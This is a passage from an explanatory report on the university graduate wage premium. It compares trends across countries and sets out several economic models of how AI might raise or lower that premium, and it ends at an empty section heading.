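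The effects of other investments varied by industry. O'Mahony and colleagues separated the four industries that file many AI patents (information and communication, finance, transport, and professional and scientific services) from the rest. In those four, a 10 percent rise in the share of capital that comes from research, design and similar work was associated with a premium about 2.3 log points higher. In the other industries, it was associated with a slightly lower premium. Spending on organisation and training raised the premium in industries that mostly use AI, but after 2005 it was associated with a lower premium in industries that create AI. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that research requires scarce technical graduates, while organisation and training require more general skills.

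The patent-heavy group has only 32 combinations of industry and country, so the exact coefficients are uncertain. The data also end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the AI they cover is mostly image recognition, prediction and similar systems. Still, the differences between industries are a reason not to assume that all technology affects graduates in the same way.

The premium may also have fallen because more graduates ended up in jobs that do not need a degree. O'Mahony and colleagues cite estimates that these graduates earn less than those in jobs matching their education, with the gap ranging from 21 percent in Finland to 43 percent in France. If the share of graduates in such jobs rises by 10 percentage points and each earns 30 percent less, average graduate pay falls by about 3 percent. Beaudry, Green and Sand describe a similar move down the job ladder in the United States,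 but in Europe the more obvious cause is that universities were producing graduates faster than employers were creating professional jobs.

### Germany, Japan and Australia

Germany's premium was flat at 75 percent in O'Mahony and colleagues' data, but German pay overall became more unequal. In *Revisiting the German Wage Structure*, Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg (2009) found that inequality in West Germany had been rising for three decades, contrary to the usual view. In the 1980s it rose only among better-paid workers, and in the 1990s it also rose among the worse-paid. They attribute the first change to technology, as in the United States, and the second mainly to events such as changes in labour supply and the weakening of wage-setting institutions. These events came about a decade later than in the United States. The findings concern inequality in general more than the graduate premium,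 but suggest that computers raised the demand for highly skilled Germans too.

Many German non-graduates have completed apprenticeships, and Germany has an especially large share of workers with intermediate qualifications. Americans who stopped at high school usually have no comparable training. A 75 percent premium over the average non-graduate may therefore reflect higher pay for skill in Germany than a similar premium does in the United States.

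In *Why Has Wage Inequality Evolved So Differently between Japan and the US?* (2016), Kawaguchi and Mori argue that the supply of graduates grew faster in Japan, which held down the pay gap there while the American one widened. By 2015 Japanese graduates earned 52 percent more than people with upper secondary education, compared with 74 percent in the United States. Japan adopted computers and factory automation as readily as any country, so it is a good example of how similar technology can lead to a different pay gap when the supply of graduates differs.

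Australia's decline is more recent. *Degree wage premium in decline since 2010, finds study* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the pay-off from post-school education has fallen over the past 15 years, based on 25 years of survey data. It says the study's economists expect a further fall as the government pushes more people into tertiary education. Australia's pay gap over upper secondary was already below average in 2015, at 40 percent. The new analysis estimates private returns, which can also change with the cost of studying, and it covers all post-school education, so the decline may not match the fall in the pay gap between university graduates and others.

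### What country comparisons add

Comparing countries helps economists separate the effects of graduate supply, technology and institutions, which are hard to tell apart within one country because they all change together. The premium rose steeply in the United States, stayed flat in Britain while the graduate share tripled, and fell in France while computers' share of capital was growing. Rich countries buy much the same computers and software, so something that differs between them, such as the supply of graduates or the way they set pay, must have had a large effect.

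Comparing countries gives only weak evidence about which factor explains the differences in their premiums. Both OECD briefs found that graduates have the largest earnings advantage where few adults are graduates, as the race model implies. But only 20 percent of Italy's 25- to 64-year-olds were graduates in 2020, compared with 33 percent in the European Union, and its graduates' earnings advantage in 2015 was 41 percent, well below the OECD average. The United States has many graduates and an unusually large earnings gap. Employers' demand, the quality of degrees and pay bargaining also matter, and can outweigh scarcity.

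Unions and employers set pay jointly for much of the workforce in the Nordic countries, which helps to explain why wage gaps there are so narrow. Crivellaro found that minimum wages and union membership reduced the premium in Europe only slightly. Gravina and Foster-McGregor (2024), cited by O'Mahony and colleagues, found lower wage inequality where employment protection was stricter. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that the American premium fell less than Europe's because looser regulation lets American firms adjust employment instead of pay. The opposite seems at least as likely, because firms that want fewer non-graduates cannot cut their wages much where collective agreements fix pay, and may hire fewer of them instead. The shift in demand would then raise unemployment and leave the premium almost unchanged.

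The size of the premium also depends on which qualifications it covers and how many graduates hold each one. The 2025 edition of the OECD's *What are the earnings advantages to education* puts the average advantage over upper secondary education at 17 percent for a short tertiary course, 39 percent for a bachelor's degree and 83 percent for a master's or doctorate. At these rates in both countries, one whose graduates split evenly between bachelor's and higher degrees would have a premium of about 61 percent, and one whose graduates split evenly between short courses and bachelor's degrees would have a premium of 28 percent.

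A shift toward younger graduates can also lower the average premium. According to the OECD's 2024 figures, graduates aged 25 to 34 earn 39 percent more on average than less-educated people of the same age, while those aged 45 to 54 earn 68 percent more. If a country starts with equal numbers of graduates in these two age groups and expands its universities until it has three younger graduates for every older one, the average premium falls from about 54 to 46 percent, even though the premium at each age is unchanged. O'Mahony and colleagues had no breakdown by age, so such a shift could also explain part of the European decline.

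### Whether the steep rise was general

The premium also rose outside the United States. Card and Lemieux found a similar increase among young men in Britain and Canada. In Germany, pay at the top of the distribution was pulling away from the rest in the 1980s. Evidence for that decade is much thinner outside the English-speaking world, so some countries there may have had a smaller rise before 1995.

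The steep, four-decade rise in the graduate premium was mainly American, and even in the United States most of it took place in two decades. In every other country discussed here, the premium has been flat or falling since the mid-1990s. Demand for graduates grew much more widely, because without that growth the premium would have fallen a long way in countries that doubled or tripled their share of graduates. The United States differed in the 1980s and 1990s because growth in the supply of graduates slowed while unions weakened and the real minimum wage fell.

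## How AI could make cognitive skill less scarce

AI could make graduates less scarce even if their number stays the same, because it can do nonroutine cognitive work such as drafting contracts, writing software and analysing data.

Ide and Talamàs (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI learns from examples, so unlike earlier computers it can pick up some of the tacit knowledge that people gain only through practice. It also removes a limit on how far that knowledge spreads. An experienced lawyer can advise one client at a time, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI model as its computing power allows.

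Economists have worked out several ways in which this could lower the premium, and each depends on conditions that may not hold.

### AI as extra graduate labour

The simplest possibility is that AI acts like a larger supply of graduates. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, build this into the race model by letting robots replace non-graduates and AI replace graduates:

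*Y* = *K*^α × [β₃*U*^γ + (1 − β₃)*S*^γ]^((1 − α)/γ)

*U* = [β₁*N*^θ + (1 − β₁)*R*^θ]^(1/θ)

*S* = [β₂*G*^φ + (1 − β₂)*M*^φ]^(1/φ)

*Y* is output and *K* is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. *U* is total non-graduate work, done by non-graduates (*N*) and robots (*R*). *S* is total graduate work, done by graduates (*G*) and AI (*M*). The βs are weights. The other Greek letters set how easily one input replaces another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − γ) between graduate and non-graduate work, and 1/(1 − φ) between AI and graduates.

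If pay equals marginal product, the ratio of graduate to non-graduate pay is:

*W* = constant × *G*^(φ − 1) × *N*^(1 − θ) × *U*^(θ − γ) × *S*^(γ − φ)

AI appears only in *S*. More AI raises *S*, which lowers *W* if φ is greater than γ, meaning that AI can replace graduates more easily than non-graduates can. AI always competes with graduates directly, but it also competes with non-graduates indirectly, because firms can use more graduate work in place of non-graduate work. The premium falls when the direct competition is stronger.

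Writing σ for the elasticity between graduate and non-graduate work, and σₘ for the one between AI and graduates, the effect is:

change in ln *W* = −(1/σ − 1/σₘ) × change in ln *S*

If AI added 10 percent (9.5 log points) to the total amount of graduate work, that would equal about four and a half years of growth in the relative supply of American graduates at the average rate from 1979 to 2017.

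| Elasticity between AI and graduates | Change in premium if σ = 1.6 | Change in premium if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | −6.0 | −1.6 |
| 4 | −3.6 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −1.2 | +3.2 |

*Log points.*

Autor, Goldin and Katz estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is 1.6 over the long run. Bengali and colleagues estimate that it has been 6 since 1997. If σ is 6, AI has to be a very close substitute for graduates to lower the premium at all, and even a perfect substitute has a small effect. Removing the whole American premium of 2026 by adding graduate work would take two and a half times as much of it if σ is 1.6, and more than thirty times as much if σ is 6.

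Bloom and colleagues run a simulation with σ at 1.5 and the elasticity between AI and graduates at 2. Graduates earn 2.00 times as much as non-graduates without AI, 1.70 times as much when the stock of AI is worth half the stock of industrial robots, and 1.52 times as much when it is worth twice as much as the robots. The direction of the change follows from the condition on φ and γ, but its size means little because the simulation counts workers in persons and AI in dollars. With the chosen weights, $8.65 billion of AI raises the amount of graduate work by 169 percent. Technology companies spend many times that on AI every year, and the premium has not collapsed.

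The assumption that AI replaces only graduates matters more than the choice of numbers. AI also answers customers' calls and processes invoices, work that many non-graduates do. If it were a perfect substitute for both groups and added 10 percent to both kinds of work, the premium would not change. Bloom and colleagues warn that more robots would offset some of AI's effect, because robots raise the premium in their model.

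### Simpler tasks

AI can also let people without much training do work that used to require it. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification, and Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate how much it could change American pay. Workers in their model have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and every task requires a certain level of each. Someone who falls short of a requirement is less productive:

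productivity = general ability × exp(−0.044 × *d*²)

Here *d* is the shortfall in one skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. A person one point short loses 4 percent of their productivity in the task, and a person three points short loses 33 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the person three points short becomes 25 percent more productive, the person one point short gains less than 5 percent, and a fully qualified person gains nothing.

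To estimate the 0.044 and the value of each skill, Althoff and Reichardt used the pay and job histories of people in the survey that Deming studied. They then asked several large language models to rate the skills required for 19,530 tasks from O*NET, the US government's occupational database, and how AI could affect those tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves about a quarter of working time and can take over 22 percent of tasks entirely. The most common change in a skill requirement is a drop of one point.

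| What AI does | How it changes a task | Average wages | Wage inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Everyone does it faster | +22% | Little change |
| Automation | A machine does it | +8% | Little change |
| Simplification | It needs less skill | −3% | Large fall |

*Moderate scenario.*

Simplification lowers average wages slightly because people in the model learn by doing challenging tasks, and they learn less from easier ones. But it accounts for the whole fall in inequality. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario, 24 percent in the moderate one and 33 percent in the rapid one. With only augmentation and automation, the ratio would rise slightly.

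Althoff and Reichardt do not calculate a graduate premium, but it would very probably fall, since graduates are concentrated among the better paid. The fall would vary by major, because verbal skill loses the most value and manual and mathematical skill lose the least. Engineering, architecture and physics are among the majors that gain relative value, while law, political science, philosophy and sociology lose it. The average premium could therefore narrow while the gap between engineering and philosophy graduates widens.

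Job advertisements provide some outside support for the language models' ratings of which occupations are easier to simplify. Advertisements for the occupations rated easier to simplify showed no unusual trend before ChatGPT, but their specialised vocabulary declined after 2022. By early 2026 the decline was 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. But employers could have changed how they write advertisements without changing whom they hire.

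The forecast also depends on who uses the tools. Less-educated workers have been slower to adopt AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add an adoption cost that reflects this, the ratio between high and low pay still falls by 15 percent, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. Their model also has no unemployment, and its task ratings come from GPT-4o and other AI models that newer ones have surpassed. If AI can automate far more than 22 percent of tasks, less work will remain that simplification could open to more people. For example, all 12 of a telemarketer's tasks count as automatable, so simplifying them would not open that job to more workers.

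### Lower barriers to entering an occupation

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, study a similar mechanism and reach the opposite conclusion about inequality. They measure an occupation's entry barrier by the months of training its tasks require. With AI, the share of tasks that need high expertise (level 4 on a scale of 5) falls from 30 to 8 percent. In the average occupation, the pool of qualified people grows by the equivalent of 11 percent of the workforce. This should lower pay in occupations where training used to keep people out, but AI also makes workers in those occupations more productive, which should raise it.

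| | Variance of log wages between occupations |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.201 |
| Lower entry barriers only | 0.187 |
| Higher productivity only | 0.253 |
| Both | 0.230 |

Inequality rises overall because the time savings are largest in the most expert occupations, where lower entry barriers let in few new workers. An occupation that needs five years of training may come to need three, but hardly any workers have between three and five years of training.

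Much of the disagreement with Althoff and Reichardt comes from one number, the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different occupations. It determines how much of a productivity gain goes to the occupation's own workers. If customers buy much more legal work when it gets cheaper, lawyers who work faster earn more. If they buy only a little more, the price of legal work drops and takes most of the gain with it. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's approximation, the change in an occupation's pay is proportional to:

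(elasticity − 1) × productivity gain − growth in labour supply from new entrants

Hosseini and Lichtinger set the elasticity at 5, so a 10 percent productivity gain offsets a 40 percent increase in the number of workers. Althoff and Reichardt set it at 1.57, midway between two published estimates, at which the same gain offsets only a 6 percent increase. With this lower value, the fall in entry barriers would probably outweigh the productivity gains in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model too. Althoff and Reichardt's value has better support because it comes from estimates for occupations, while Hosseini and Lichtinger describe theirs only as standard. The two models also differ in how they measure productivity gains, and Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out inequality within occupations, which simplification also reduces.

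The change would be slow. In a version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model where people have to retrain to change occupation, lower barriers reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and four-fifths of that reduction takes nine years.

### Which tasks AI takes away

Simplification makes a task easier for the worker, whereas automation removes it from the job. The effect of automation on pay depends on whether the task was one of the job's harder or easier ones. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) start from the observation that jobs are bundles of tasks. A lawyer argues cases and also files expense claims, and only people who can do the hardest task can do the job. Automating the hard tasks allows more people to qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If the easy tasks are automated instead, the remaining workers spend more of their time on expert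 work, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

Software took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left mostly with problem-solving, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and stocking shelves.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
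| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, reasoning that rare words specific to a field, such as "conduit", signal specialised knowledge. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay grew by about 1.8 log points more than otherwise expected and its employment by about 5 log points less. There was no clear difference in the effect on pay between score changes caused by losing old tasks and those caused by adding new ones.

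They also calculated how each occupation's expertise score would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. Expertise and pay fell in occupations whose scores would have dropped, while pay rose in those whose scores would have risen. This helps explain why routine jobs disappeared but pay for routine work didn't consistently fall.

Changes in expertise account for only a few percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations. The vocabulary score works badly for managers, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson also couldn't tell how much of the fall in an occupation's pay came from the same people earning less and how much came from less skilled people moving in. The difference matters for the graduate premium. Suppose an occupation employs 100 graduates at $40 an hour, and AI takes over its expert tasks. Pay drops to $34, and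 50 non-graduates who had earned $20 elsewhere move in. The graduates lose 15 percent and the newcomers gain 70 percent. Both changes narrow the premium, but pay data for that occupation alone would include only the graduates' loss.

Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*, arguing that it matters which tasks AI automates as well as how many. By Hosseini and Lichtinger's ratings, AI can automate about 30 percent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For the teaching assistants, these include expert tasks such as grading and preparing course material, so the pool of qualified people grows by nearly 30 percent of the workforce. For the engineers, they are mostly documentation and record keeping, so the pool barely changes. The premium would fall if most graduate jobs were like the teaching assistant's, and could rise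 if most were like the engineer's.

### How firms organise knowledge

These models treat each worker separately, but a lot of graduate pay comes from helping other people. Ide and Talamàs study firms in which less knowledgeable people handle ordinary cases and pass the difficult ones up to experts. Each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Answering a colleague's question takes an expert a fraction *h* of the time it takes to work on a problem. A worker with knowledge *z* needs help with a share 1 − *z* of problems, so one expert can support 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)] such workers. If *h* is ½ and the workers can solve 40 percent of problems alone, each expert can support about 3.3 workers.

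Ide and Talamàs model AI as having its own level of knowledge. An autonomous AI can solve problems by itself as well as advise people. If it solves 85 percent of problems, it brings in 0.85 per problem attempted, so the computing power to run it costs 0.85, and nobody with the same knowledge can earn more than that. An assistant AI can only answer questions. They assume there is far more computing power than people to advise, so an assistant's advice should cost almost nothing.

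The pay levels below come from solving the model with *h* at ½ and knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person who solves every problem alone produces 1. Graduates here are the 40 percent with the most knowledge.

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay at knowledge 0.85 | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Graduate premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 90% |
| Assistant AI, knowledge 0.425 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 78% |
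| Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | 0.27 | 1.48 | 2.00 | 233% |
| Assistant AI, knowledge 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 6% |
| Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 71% |

An AI assistant helps the least knowledgeable because it solves problems they cannot and never competes for their jobs. It takes advisory work from experts, so their pay falls. A basic autonomous AI hurts beginners by competing with them for ordinary work, and benefits the best experts by giving them a cheap workforce to supervise. Those experts then stop helping human beginners, who have to rely on less knowledgeable advisers. Ide and Talamàs cite field research in investment banks, where junior analysts have grown more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once needed the juniors.

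An advanced autonomous AI raises pay for the least and most knowledgeable workers and lowers it for people whose knowledge is close to its own. In the example, the premium falls from 90 to 71 percent because a large share of graduates are close to the AI's level, even though pay rises for the most knowledgeable graduates. A lower average premium is therefore compatible with a widening gap among graduates, such as the one that Autor, Goldin and Katz found after 2000.

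The early chat tools were assistants, but companies now also sell agents that carry out whole projects. In the model, total output is higher when AI is autonomous, so firms have a reason to use it that way. Pay gaps that narrow while people use AI for advice could widen again once AI does the work alone, unless it is by then good enough to compete with most graduates. Trials of chat assistants are therefore a poor guide to how agents will affect the premium.

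The model's exact figures depend on the numbers chosen, and ranking people by a single measure of knowledge is a larger simplification. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models knowledge as having two dimensions, with neither people nor AI ahead on both. In that model, each can solve problems that the other cannot, and together they can solve some that neither could alone. Graduates who know things that AI does not would have a better chance of keeping their premium than the one-dimensional model implies.

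### The degree as a signal

If employers pay graduates more partly because a degree identifies capable people, the premium could fall without any change in what graduates can do. A signal of ability works only if it is harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones, and AI removes much of that difference in unsupervised writing.

Suppose capable workers produce $40 an hour and others $20, and employers cannot tell them apart except by their degrees. Of 100 people, 40 are graduates, of whom 36 are capable, and 60 are non-graduates, of whom 18 are capable. Employers pay graduates their average output of $38 and non-graduates theirs of $26, a premium of 46 percent. If AI then lets 12 of the less capable non-graduates complete a degree, average output falls to $33.85 among graduates and rises to $27.50 among non-graduates. The premium halves to 23 percent, although everyone produces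 as much as before.

Job applications show how quickly this can happen. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, where clients hire freelancers. Clients used to pay more for workers whose letters were closely tailored to the job, but stopped after large language models arrived. Galdin and Silbert estimate that when letters carry no information, the most able fifth of workers get hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

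University coursework has the same problem. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised psychology exams at a British university. Markers failed to flag 94 percent of them and, on average, gave them higher grades than real students' answers.

Neither study measured what employers pay for a degree, and the two findings could push the premium in opposite directions. If coursework grades become unreliable, a degree becomes a weaker signal of skill. But if cover letters and written tests also become unreliable, employers may rely more on whatever is still hard to fake, such as a degree from a selective university with supervised exams. Universities can protect the signal by assessing more work in person. A weaker signal therefore seems more likely to widen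 the gap between well-regarded and little-known degrees than to remove the premium.

### When AI does nearly all cognitive work

At the extreme, AI could do almost everything that graduates do at work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows that if AI is a perfect substitute for a kind of labour and firms still use both, the wage must equal the price of AI, just as clerks' pay followed the price of computers in Autor, Levy and Murnane's model. If AI could do an hour of a financial analyst's work for $5, the analyst would earn $5 an hour in that job.

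The premium would then depend on what else graduates could do. If manual work still needed people, demand for it would probably rise as cognitive work became cheap. In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, cleaning and building maintenance already have the largest wage increase of any occupational group. Non-graduates could briefly earn more than graduates, but a large negative premium would probably not last, because most graduates can also learn manual jobs, and those who switched would lower wages in them.

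A few people might still earn a great deal. In Ide and Talamàs's model, some people at the top always gain unless AI can solve every problem, but they need to know more as AI improves. The paper also considers a case in which computing power exceeds the work available, leaving everyone who knows less than the AI unemployed. Pay statistics for such an economy would cover only the people still working and could show large premiums for a very small group.

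In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) look at overall wages rather than the gap between graduates and other workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation starts with the simplest and moves up. In their model, wages depend on a race between automation, which pushes people into a shrinking set of tasks, and capital accumulation, which makes their work in the remaining tasks more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages can rise indefinitely. If the complexity of the tasks people can do is limited and automation reaches that limit, wages collapse, and they can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

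The premium is a ratio, so it would look much the same whether AI lowered graduates' pay to the level of non-graduates' or lowered both to the same, even lower level. It can fall because non-graduates earn more, as when AI simplifies tasks, or because graduates earn less, as when AI acts as extra graduate labour. To tell these cases apart, economists need to track the real pay and employment of both groups as well as the premium.

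## What could keep the premium up

AI lowers the premium only if it makes graduates' work less scarce. Automating part of that work may not do so, because the remaining tasks can become more valuable and cheaper services can attract more customers. New occupations may also need graduates at first. If the premium falls anyway, fewer people may go to university, which would make graduates scarcer again. Each of these arguments has historical or theoretical support, but most weaken as AI gets better at graduates' work.

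### Jobs made of complementary tasks

In many jobs, poor work on one task spoils the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such jobs using the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, and the quality of a task rises with the time the worker spends on it.

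Suppose a lawyer divides an eight-hour day between research and advising clients. Each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, and output is the product of the two qualities, so an even split gives 4 × 4 = 16. If AI takes over the research, the lawyer can spend all eight hours on advice, raising its quality from 4 to 8.

| Quality of AI research | Quality of AI advice | Output with the lawyer advising | Output of AI alone |
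|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 96 | 72 |
| 12 | 12 | 96 | 144 |

If AI does research half as well as the lawyer, output stays the same, because the lawyer's better advice makes up for the worse research. If AI does research better than that, output rises. When AI research is excellent, output is limited mainly by advice, and an extra hour of advice adds 12 units, compared with 4 when the lawyer did both tasks. The lawyer's pay can therefore rise substantially even though AI does half of the job.

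In the second-to-last row, AI can give passable advice, and the lawyer adds only 24 units to what the firm could produce without one. In the last row, AI gives better advice than the lawyer, who therefore adds nothing. Pay could start to fall well before AI overtakes the lawyer, since the firm already has an alternative. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages is less predictable once full automation becomes credible.

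The premium also depends on what happens to non-graduates. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that firms have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million to automate a job's only remaining task, it saves the whole wage, but if 19 other tasks remain, it still needs the worker. Imas counts at least seven or eight complementary tasks in a management consultant's job, while a long-haul trucker mostly drives. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, a job that doesn't require a degree. If self-driving trucks spread before AI can do most of a consultant's work, the premium could rise because non-graduates' wages fall. But some graduate jobs, such as translation, also have few tasks.

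The order of a job's tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) points out that each hand-off between AI and a person adds work. If AI can do three of a job's six steps and those three come in a row, it can finish them all before handing the work back. If they alternate with steps that need a person, the extra hand-offs cancel much of the gain. AI can therefore affect two jobs quite differently even if it can do the same share of the steps in each. If AI can reliably complete longer chains of steps, the hand-offs will protect jobs less.

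### Skills that AI may never learn

A bottleneck would last if it depended on a skill that AI could not acquire. *The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) divides skill into two kinds. Distributional skill is codified knowledge and analysis, which AI learns from text and other records. First-personal skill, such as a teacher's sense that a pupil has shut down, comes from living through situations.

In some tasks one kind of skill can replace the other. A customer who gets the right answer from a call centre doesn't need much empathy. In others the two are complements, as when a doctor explains a cancer diagnosis. Wong assumes that AI has no first-personal skill however cheap computing becomes, so people keep the complementary tasks forever. As other things get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes on these tasks, which pushes up pay for first-personal skill. The economist William Baumol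 used similar reasoning to explain why health care and education get more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

In Wong's benchmark, where half of all tasks are complementary, the real price of first-personal skill rises to about 4.5 times its starting level. The price of distributional skill dips by 6 percent and then rises to 3.3 times its starting level, so its price relative to first-personal skill falls by 28 percent.

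Wong doesn't calculate a graduate premium, but a simple example shows how these prices could change it. Suppose a graduate earns $25 an hour for distributional skill and $15 for first-personal skill, and a non-graduate earns $8 and $14. The premium is 82 percent ($40 against $22). At Wong's final prices, the graduate earns $150 and the non-graduate $89. Both are far better off, but the premium falls to 68 percent.

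The result reverses if the protected tasks mostly need knowledge rather than personal experience. Distributional skill then gains 36 percent in relative value, and the premium in the example rises to about 97 percent. Wong considers it more realistic that the protected tasks mostly need personal experience, because AI has mostly taken over routine information work so far. The size of the protected domain is also uncertain. First-personal pay rises 2.6-fold if 65 percent of tasks are complementary, and 15-fold if only 25 percent are.

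Either way, the effects would differ a lot between graduate occupations. Wong scored 746 American occupations on how much they involve caring for, persuading and coordinating people. Nurses, primary school teachers and managers have high AI exposure scores, as paralegals and bookkeepers do, but their jobs involve much more of this kind of work. The premium could hold up in teaching and nursing and shrink in office jobs that mainly involve working with documents.

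The protected tasks stay protected permanently only if AI's first-personal skill is exactly zero. Take a task that weights both skills equally and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, so that output is their harmonic mean. A person with one unit of each skill produces 1. AI with ten units of distributional skill and no first-personal skill produces nothing. But with even 0.1 units of first-personal skill, it would produce about 0.2, and it would be cheaper to use once it cost less than a fifth of the person's wage. AI systems can learn from recordings of conversations and from people's reactions to them, so the assumption of exactly zero skill is hard to defend.

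Demand for human skills doesn't guarantee higher pay either. Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024), in *Complement or substitute?*, studied nearly 10 million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Those that asked for AI skills were more likely than others to also ask for analytical thinking, teamwork and resilience. But among the advertisements for AI roles, only those that asked for resilience offered clearly higher pay, by about 5 percent. Employers may not pay extra for a skill they want if enough applicants have it.

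### When AI can do every task

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job, including a therapist's, with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it does not. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may not be.

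Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all bottleneck work, at least alongside people. If people alone did some of it, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and moving some computing power to it would raise output. Once AI is doing a worker's most demanding task, the hourly wage becomes:

wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to do an hour of the person's work

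Workers who can do a bottleneck task that AI cannot may earn a large scarcity premium until AI learns the last such task. Their wages then drop suddenly if automation was limited by what AI could do rather than by the supply of computing power.

If replacing an hour of a graduate's work takes 15 units of computing, replacing an hour of a non-graduate's takes 10, and a unit costs $2, the graduate earns $30 an hour and the non-graduate $20, a premium of 50 percent. If the price of computing falls to $1.50 a unit, they earn $22.50 and $15. Both have lost a quarter of their pay, but the premium is still 50 percent. In the model, graduates' work need not take more computing to replace. If an hour of roofing took more than an hour of accounting, roofers would earn more than accountants.

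Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would end up higher than before AI. Workers could always keep producing without AI, so a competitive market cannot pay them less in total than they would earn that way. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, and the wages of any particular group could still fall. But when Korinek and Suh hold capital fixed, total wages first rise with the share of automated tasks and then fall, although output keeps growing.

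### New occupations

Past technologies also created new kinds of work. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) identified this work from job titles added to the Census Bureau's index, such as "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. They matched the titles to individuals' descriptions of their own jobs in the 1940 and 1950 censuses and in the American Community Survey from 2011 to 2023.

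In 2011–2023, 18.3 percent of workers held a job title that had appeared since 1970. They earned 15.6 log points more than other workers, mostly because new titles are common in well-paid occupations. Among otherwise similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was 1.8 log points.

The advantage is larger for recent titles, especially those linked to technology.

| Title introduced | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other |
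|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | about 0 | −1.3 |

*Extra pay in 2011–2023, in log points.*

Autor, Chin and colleagues think the pay advantage fades as more people learn the work, much as graduates lose their advantage with a technology as it ages. But they could not follow the same job titles over time, so the newest titles might simply be better paid. They also cannot tell how much of the fading comes from more people having the skill and how much from falling demand for it.

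Young and highly educated workers get new work first. People with postgraduate degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have a new job title than comparable high school graduates in the same occupation. This supports the premium, but the direct effect is small. Even if new titles paid 4.7 log points more, as the newest ones do, a 2.9-point difference would add only about 0.1 log points to the premium. If graduates were 20 points more likely to have new titles and earned the full 15.6 log points extra, the effect would be about 3 log points. New work may raise the premium more by increasing overall demand for graduates, which this calculation leaves out.

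New work hasn't always favoured graduates, however. In 1950 more than four in ten workers with new job titles were in production or clerical jobs, while in 2011–2023 more than four in ten were in professional or managerial jobs. Autor, Chin and colleagues studied counties where the US government financed large factories during the Second World War. In 1940 there was no difference between these counties and similar ones in the share of employment in new titles, but by 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with the factories. Nearly all of the extra new work was linked to technology, and the effect was about twice as large in manufacturing. New work seems to follow demand, so AI could create it for technicians and carers as readily as for analysts.

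If AI can also learn the new work, the advantage may not last long enough to matter. New expertise is scarce because people take time to learn it, but a firm can copy an AI model that has already learned it. If training for a new job costs a fifth of a year's pay and the job pays 9.6 percent more (9.1 log points), the training takes just over two years to pay off. If AI masters the work within 18 months, workers would not earn back the cost of the training. The advantage may last longer in new jobs that leave few written records for AI to learn from.

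### More customers for cheaper services

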